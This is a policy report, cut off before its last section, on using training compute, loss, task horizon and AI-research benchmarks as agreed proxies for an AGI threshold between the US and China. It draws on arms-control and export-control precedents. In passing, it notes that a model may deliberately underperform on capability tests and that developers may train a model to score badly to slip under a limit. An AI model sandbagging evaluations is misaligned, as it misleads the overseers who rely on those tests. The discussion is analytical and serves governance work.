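# Compute limits and capability tests as agreed stand-ins for the AGI threshold between states

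## The disagreement over AGI and the need for a measurable stand-in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build one, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Researchers disagree about how to define AGI and when it will arrive, so neither government can say with authority when a rival has reached it. In this report, the "AGI threshold" is the disputed point at which an AI system matches human cognitive ability broadly enough to change the balance of power between states.

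States that cannot measure the AGI threshold directly or agree on it might still agree on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's error in predicting text, the length of the tasks it can complete, and its results on tests of AI research. An agreement would also need a cutoff, the value of the proxy at which a rule, such as a duty to notify the other side, starts to apply.

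Arms control offers both a precedent for using a measurable stand-in and a warning about it. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Over the following years, both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each. Launchers were the easiest quantity to check, but their number did not track the danger very closely, and AI proxies have the same weakness.

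No two rival states have yet adopted a proxy of this kind for AI. Most of what is known about how such measures work comes from domestic law, company proposals and independent testers, so its lessons for rival governments are partly inferred.

### Why a state might attack a rival's AI programme

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state may have a reason to strike first if it believes its rival is about to cross the AGI threshold. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

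Their argument is roughly that if one state builds AI that can itself do AI research, its programme could speed up sharply, and the state might soon hold weapons that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger the rival too. The rival can accept neither outcome, and both become harder to prevent as time passes, so it acts early. It can corrupt training runs through covert cyberattacks, attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb the building. This is preventive sabotage, an attack on a rival's AI programme meant to stop it before it reaches a feared capability.

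Data centres are large, stationary and hard to protect, so attacking them is easier than defending them. Each state knows this about the other, so each should expect any bid for sole control of advanced AI to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it fairly describes the great powers' current position. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and to site data centres away from cities.

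The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows a launch that radar can detect, but sabotage has to come before the feared capability exists, so the attacker acts on a forecast.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises this difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can see how far the other has progressed, and Arnold doubts that they can see well enough. Outsiders can observe chips and buildings, but a better training method is hard to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with a strong model built on comparatively modest hardware. A government that watches only hardware can miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary expansion for a final push to AGI and start an unnecessary war.

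In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that a rival does not need complete information, because AI companies leak and spies can learn much that satellites cannot. They also focus on a narrower event than superintelligence, the point at which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors with little human help. Their reply is stronger on how a rival could detect AI progress than on where the threshold lies. Research becomes automated gradually, so even a spy who reads every internal message at a laboratory still has to decide how much automation is too much.

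### Four places to draw the line

Even two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, define AGI differently. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including genius. *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that one test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

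Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI": an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, which do not include deriving general relativity. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reported Legg's own estimate a month later. The dates are close enough that a foreign intelligence analyst could mistake them for one forecast, though they refer to quite different machines.

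Hendrycks and Khoja worry about the automation of AI research, which leaves out most of what people can do. A system that designs and runs machine learning experiments better than any human team would qualify even if it could not manage a household budget. Strategists care about this ability because AI systems that are better at research can build even better AI researchers. But "AI research" includes writing code, running experiments, reading the results and choosing which question to ask, and a system may be very good at writing code but poor at choosing questions.

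Defence ministries have most reason to care about a decisive military advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the related phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether an AI system gives its owner a decisive military advantage depends largely on how quickly the owner's armed forces put it to use and how well the rival defends itself. The same model might provide such an advantage this year and none the next, after the rival has caught up, so a laboratory test of the model alone could not establish whether it provides one.

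These lines matter more because AI systems improve unevenly and can cross them at different times. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) took as its standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided cognition into ten areas and graded models on each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored a little under 60% overall and close to nothing on storing new long-term memories. Newer models are much stronger, but there is no reason to expect every gap to close at the same speed.

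A laboratory might have a system that does most of the laboratory's own AI research but forgets what it learned last week and cannot keep a small office running for a month. The system would not be AGI by Hassabis's definition, and probably not by Legg's. Officials in the laboratory's country could sincerely tell a rival state that AGI is still years away. But the rival's analysts, who have been watching research automation, would conclude by their own definition that the laboratory had already reached AGI. They would see the reassurance as a lie, and as evidence that the country was secretly racing ahead.

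The opposite mistake is also possible. A company might announce that it has reached AGI, meaning only the minimal kind, perhaps to please investors. Generals abroad could take this as a claim about military power and, although no one has deceived anyone, press for an attack on a system that could not have threatened them.

A shared number would remove this source of error. If both governments had agreed that a training run above a certain size, or a certain test score, calls for notification, neither would need to judge whether the other's system is "really" AGI. A rival would have to be able to check the number, and it would have to bear some relation to the danger. The number could give both sides the same signal to argue about, though it would not remove the fear behind the sabotage argument.

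### How developers make a model, and where each proxy takes its reading

The candidate measures come from different moments in a model's life, so it helps to know how developers build one.

A language model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds it a very large body of data, mostly text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. The training software measures the error against what actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The model's average error on text it has not seen is its pretraining loss. A model that usually gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a lower loss than one that usually gives it one tenth.

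Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. To estimate training compute, an inspector would multiply the number of chips by their useful speed and by the running time. For instance, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

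After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers make it useful through post-training. They show it examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a person or program grades the attempts, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make well-graded behaviour more likely. Post-training also uses compute, and it can raise a model's abilities considerably without changing the recorded pretraining loss.

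Last, the developer runs the model, for its own staff or for customers. Running the model does not by itself change its parameters, but how people run it affects what it can do. They can give it a web browser and a place to run code, let it reason for longer before it answers, or set many copies to work on one problem. Testers make the same choices. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning they use to bring out a model's full ability, and careless elicitation produces a score that is too low.

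| Proxy | What it measures | Where the reading comes from | Earliest useful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total arithmetic operations used in training | Pretraining and post-training | Before the run starts, from the planned chips and duration |
| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting unseen text | The pretrained model | During pretraining, from tests on partly trained versions |
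| Capability index | One score computed from results on many benchmarks | The model in use | Once there is a working model to test |
| Task horizon | Length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% | The model in use, with tools | Once there is a working model to test |
| AI research benchmark | How well a system does the work of developing AI | The model in use, with tools | Once there is a working model to test |

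A government that relies on compute limits can object to a training run before the model exists, but it will know little about what the model will be able to do. Tests of a working model measure more directly the abilities that states fear, but by the time they produce a result, the developer already has the model, and someone may have copied or stolen it.

### Where talks between Washington and Beijing stand

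An agreed measure would matter most for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, but their official talks on AI have been limited. They held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that human beings must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the administration in Washington changed, which the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to who had staffed it. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. By then the two countries had gone two years without an official conversation about AI, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) called remarkable.

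Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted that the US and China would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The statements on AI that followed Xi's state visit that month contain no such definition, and they use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" both times, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Yet the White House also maintained that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI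 in general, so readers of diplomatic texts now have to distinguish it from the far-beyond-human system that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind.

Under the September agreement, the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and open a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. 玉渊谭天, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, took up the same gap in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), which listed possible topics for the next round. One was a common scheme for grading risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Another was which incidents a country must report, how fast, and what happens if it does not. The account argued that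 later coordination is impossible without a common definition of major risk. This was commentary, not an official agenda, but it is the closest the public discussion came to the idea of an agreed threshold.

On the American side, the closest thing to a measurable stand-in was testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would not settle which test results should cause alarm. A week later, the talks were still pending and the incident channel was still mostly undefined. It was unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China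 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but he said of "minimum" that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump spoke out against strong regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two leaders also issued a joint declaration with President Putin. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers reform of the United Nations, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk, but does not mention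 AI.

The one specific AI commitment from Shenzhen concerns weapons, and it comes from Bessent's account on American television. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the same interview, he also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is narrower, and its scope depends on what counts as "major". More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Both versions cover how armed forces use AI and place no limit on how capable an AI system either country may build.

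The planned November exchange took place if the leaders' own talks about AI count as one. IANS, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), had read the September text as pointing to their Shenzhen meeting. No public account up to early December describes a separate session between officials, so that remains unconfirmed. No one who described the Shenzhen talks has mentioned a compute limit, a test score or any other measure of AI progress, with or without a cutoff, and there is no public record of the two governments discussing one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

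## What makes a measure acceptable to rivals and useful as a warning

If Washington and Beijing consider a measure of AI progress, their negotiators will have to ask whether both governments could accept it and whether it would warn them of real danger. A measure can do well on one count and badly on the other, as the SALT limits on launchers did.

### What rivals can accept and what tracks danger

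Rivals can agree on a measure only if they interpret its definition the same way. Training compute looks like a plain count of operations, but two honest engineers can arrive at different totals if only one includes abandoned runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Measuring it should also expose few secrets. A company that had to hand over its model's parameters to prove that it was within a limit would be giving its rival what they are competing to build.

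Developers can also manipulate a measure by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones to stay under a compute limit, or by training a model to do badly on a capability test. Both sides must also be able to bear the delay, expense and intrusion that a measure brings, which seldom fall evenly. For example, inspections of every large data centre would most burden the country with the most data centres.

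To be useful as a warning, the measure should also miss few dangerous systems and flag few harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff reduces misses but adds false alarms, and both errors are serious when states are considering sabotage. The measure should stay valid as methods change, because developers may soon get the same capability from a smaller training run or a different kind of training. It must also give a result early enough for someone to act on it.

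These demands conflict because inputs are the easiest things to count, while the harm comes from outputs. Inspectors can count chips and meter electricity without seeing the model. But what the finished system can do also depends on data, algorithms, post-training and tools, and a developer can improve any of these without adding a chip. Tests of the finished system measure something much closer to the harm, but they require access to the system, agreement on the tasks, and some assurance that the testers brought out its full ability. A rival will find all of these hard to grant. Compute is still useful as a warning in at least one respect, because it can be measured early.

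In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a US–China agreement that relies mainly on limiting an input, training compute. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They think inspectors could check compliance because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading developer needs thousands of them.

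Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, so they set the limit low. R1, DeepSeek's model of January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal. Better algorithms would make runs under the limit more capable every year, so the draft also restricts research on algorithms. That restriction is far harder to define and verify than a compute limit. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, so they consider a false alarm a minor harm. Governments that want the economic benefits of AI would probably consider it a greater one.

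In several older cases, arms control and export control officials used a countable quantity to stand for a danger. None of these cases involved software, but they show how such measures work once governments have to operate under them.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974, President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Test yield served as a stand-in for each side's progress on powerful new warheads, which the other side could not see. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the limit mattered partly because large warheads of proven reliability affect a country's ability to strike first.

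The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining inside the American government. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Kissinger learned that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and he raised the American offer before the Soviets had replied. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of the three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was most likely chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since very large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated site in the Arctic.

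The limit did not take effect until 1976. Before then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the coming limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. A compute limit with a start date two years away would give AI developers a similar reason to do their largest training runs before it took effect.

From abroad, each side had to infer yield from the seismic waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. Stations around the world recorded the P wave, which usually arrives first, and analysts converted it into a magnitude:

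magnitude = log (amplitude ÷ period) + correction for distance

They averaged the magnitudes from many stations and then solved a second equation for the yield:

magnitude = a + b × log (yield) + correction for the test site

The constants a and b came from American explosions in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, all of known yield. But hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

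Air Force monitors began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the formula needed a correction for the Soviet site, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, lawful explosions near the limit looked like violations, and from 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. The same methods put about as many American tests as Soviet ones over the limit. The United States also kept its values of a and b secret, so Moscow could not reproduce the figures behind the accusations.

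Random error caused a separate dispute. American officials put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore be testing at twice the limit. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or lower, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A state that cheats cannot control whether the error makes a test look smaller or larger, and each further illegal test adds to the risk of exposure.

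Analysts can also reduce random error by combining methods whose errors are independent. If each of n methods is uncertain by a factor K, the combined uncertainty is a factor of K raised to the power 1/√n, so three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. Combining methods would also help with AI tests, where a score from a few dozen tasks is noisy. It would not reduce a bias that all the methods share, such as the one introduced when a model deliberately underperforms on every test.

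Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for an environmental group that had placed its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site, and their article blames Washington for delaying a complete test ban. But the technical case does not rest on them alone. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, the seismologist Sykes (1987) had recalculated the Soviet yields and found that American estimates were generally too high. The limit also appears to have worked well as a proxy, since Sykes concluded that compliance with it had restrained Soviet warhead development.

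The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that foreign seismologists could calibrate their formulas and correct the bias. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the Senate delayed partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. Rivals who adopt a measure for AI would do better to exchange calibration data before the limit applies.

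President Reagan wanted a different instrument, CORRTEX, which used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and engineers calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3, though an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also required foreign technicians at a nuclear test site, which would once have been unthinkable.

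In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried their methods on one explosion in Nevada, on 17 August, and one in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Beforehand, the Americans gave Soviet specialists a CORRTEX unit to dismantle and inspect. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the instrument's stated error. If a country tests right up to a limit, any method will measure some of its tests as above it.

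The United States and the Soviet Union had foreseen this in the 1970s, when they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be grounds for consultation but not a violation. A new protocol in 1990 introduced checks well below the limit. According to FAS, a planned yield above 35 kilotons triggered on-site inspection, and one above 50 kilotons triggered measurement by CORRTEX-type methods. The treaty entered into force that December. By then the limit had become much less relevant to the danger, because more accurate missiles needed less explosive power and weapon designers had become better at extrapolating from small tests.

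Seismologists could calibrate their estimates against an explosion's one true yield, which the country that set it off could measure from the radioactive debris. An AI model has no single true ability, since its score depends on how testers draw out what it can do. Seismometers on other continents can also detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but a training run produces no comparable signal, so a foreign government would depend far more on access or espionage. Joint tests of AI models, similar to the 1988 experiment, would have to overcome both differences.

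### Export limits on computer speed

For decades, the United States has required licences to sell fast computers to countries it distrusts. It used a machine's speed as a stand-in for its military usefulness, for instance in designing submarines, aircraft and nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from a computer's technical specifications without running any program on it.

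Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. *Export Controls* (2000), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the early rises for the group of countries that included China and Russia. In January 1996 the level was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones, and by August 2000 it was 28,000 for both. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the level to 85,000. A year later, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the President announced a level of 190,000, about 27 times the civilian level of six years earlier.

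In August 2000, the White House expected computers with eight processors and a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the control threshold slightly above them, at 28,000. GAO objected that this reasoning addressed what the government could still control but not what was dangerous. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the latest change released for civilian buyers. The President's report to Congress mentioned 22 applications and did not assess what any of them would mean for national security. Six years later, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found the official case incomplete.

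Buyers could also get around the limit by linking small machines. GAO reported that people had built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, from readily available parts that needed no licence. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that such clusters were harder to operate than to build. That difficulty gave the United States some time, but it did not fix the flaw in the rule, which applied the limit to each machine separately.

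The unit was also failing, because MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast data moved through the machine. It also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for video and sound. Counting this arithmetic overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

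The bureau considered alternatives that included memory and the connections between processors. These would have reflected real performance more closely, but the bureau rejected them because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Ease of agreement outweighed accuracy, even though the United States was choosing a formula with its export control partners and not with its rivals.

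The new formula counted only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. It took a machine's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplied it by 0.9 for vector computers, which are special-order machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, or by 0.3 for all other computers. The result was a figure in "weighted teraFLOPS". The level of 0.75 therefore covered vector computers from about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other computers from 2.5 trillion. It took account of clusters that China had already built from commercial parts. This level also rose over time. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2021), the group of states that coordinates these controls, raised it from 29 to 70, more than 90 times the level set fifteen years earlier.

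Some old cutoffs stayed in the American rules through neglect. In 2006, one part still had a level of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. In another part, officials had repeatedly forgotten to update a figure of 500 when they raised the main limit.

The 2006 formula dropped arithmetic on short numbers, those of 16 bits or fewer, and nobody had much reason at the time to notice this weakness. AI developers now do most of their training with such numbers. The formula, built around the needs of weapons laboratories, was therefore of little use for measuring AI computing, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department wrote a separate rule for AI chips that were fast both at processing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, whose slower data exchange put it outside the rule. A year later, the department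 removed the data-exchange test.

Export limits differ from an AI agreement in two important ways. They apply to a machine's speed, whereas the compute cutoffs in current law apply to the total computation used in training, and a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough. The United States could also raise its export limits without asking Moscow or Beijing. If two rivals had to agree on every change, an outdated cutoff might stay in force for years, or one side might stop observing it.

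### Warship tonnage and nuclear material

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used tonnage as a stand-in for a fleet's fighting power. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and it limited any new ship to 35,000 tons. Because a ship's weight varies with what it carries, the negotiators defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship complete and crewed, with its weapons, ammunition and provisions on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out the fuel suited navies that had to cross oceans.

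The treaty had no inspectors, so governments declared their own figures. The limits on battleships largely held for more than a decade, and the signatories scrapped many ships to meet them. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but did not limit in number. Navies built up to that size and sometimes past it. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia put in to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British established that she was well over the limit. Japan, which resented its smaller share, left the treaty at the end of that year.

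AI developers could respond to a limit on the largest training runs in much the same way, by putting more effort into post-training or by training many models just under the limit. But a model's parameters, once stolen, can be copied in hours, while each new battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a number to set how small a loss its inspectors must be able to notice. This "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It does not limit what a state may own, and some states hold tonnes of plutonium under inspection. For material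 that a state could turn into a bomb quickly, the agency aims to notice the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the operator's books. This works well for fuel rods, which they can count, but less well for plants that process plutonium in bulk. If a plant separates eight tonnes a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, inspectors cannot tell whether 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, are missing. Critics also consider the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. The worst failure was in Iraq, which before 1991 pursued a bomb largely at undeclared sites, where the IAEA was not counting anything and the figure was therefore irrelevant. In 1997 the agency's board approved a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives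 inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

An AI agreement could, like the IAEA, use a number to guide inspection without forbidding anything, but its number would be less stable. The physics of a chain reaction determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same figures for decades. No comparable constant relates FLOP to danger, and the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve.

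## Writing a limit on training compute

People who draft AI agreements usually start with training compute. It is a single number, developers have to estimate it before a run to book enough chips, and outsiders can at least partly observe the data centres. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit compute instead.

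Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that a developer cannot easily dodge a limit by using less compute, because a smaller run with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model, its data or its code. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, on optimistic assumptions and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A limit that high would not affect most universities and start-ups.

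### Estimating a model's compute

Engineers estimate the pretraining compute of most language models with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter in use and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

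DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and built R1 on it. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than three times the limit Scher and colleagues drafted, but only a third of the main cutoff in EU law and a thirtieth of California's.

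An inspector who counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times as much, and would wrongly place V3 far above the EU cutoff. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. An agreement would have to specify that N means active parameters. Otherwise, one side could accuse the other of a violation because the two had counted parameters differently.

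Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and running time, but the useful speed is only a share of the chips' peak. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half their peak, training took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If they ran at 35%, the total would be about 30% lower. A foreign inspector might count the chips and the hours but would still need to check what share of peak speed the chips reached.

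The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the cutoff. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear explosions close to 150 kilotons. Rival states could avoid some of this problem by agreeing that the estimate plus its margin of error must stay below the limit.

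### The cutoffs in domestic law

The main cutoff in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Officials presume that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a "systemic risk". Under the guidelines, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the cutoff or learning that it will, which can happen before training begins. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

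Officials can overrule the threshold in either direction. A developer above 10²⁵ can contest the presumption, but it has to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless. The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ in the same class, but it first has to find that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, although those with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the delays it introduced concern high-risk AI systems, such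 as those in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied a reporting rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to tell the government about planned and current training, explain how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

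California adopted the same number in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recounts that he questioned at the time whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all.

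Heim and Koessler cite an early draft of a Chinese AI law, written by legal scholars, that lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI". The draft is not law, but it suggests that Chinese negotiators would not see a compute cutoff as strange or purely Western.

Each of these cutoffs applies within one legal system and identifies companies for extra reporting and testing. None of them forbids a training run. If a harmless model exceeds the cutoff, the company fills in forms and perhaps hires a lawyer. A regulator can demand documents from a company and fine it for lying, but a rival government can do neither.

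The EU rules also apply to models that companies put on the European market. They do not cover models that a laboratory uses only for its own research, and the Act exempts systems built solely for military use. A rival would fear those models most. Negotiators could borrow definitions and formulas from these laws, but the laws provide no evidence that a state would report a secret military run.

### Proposed limits between states

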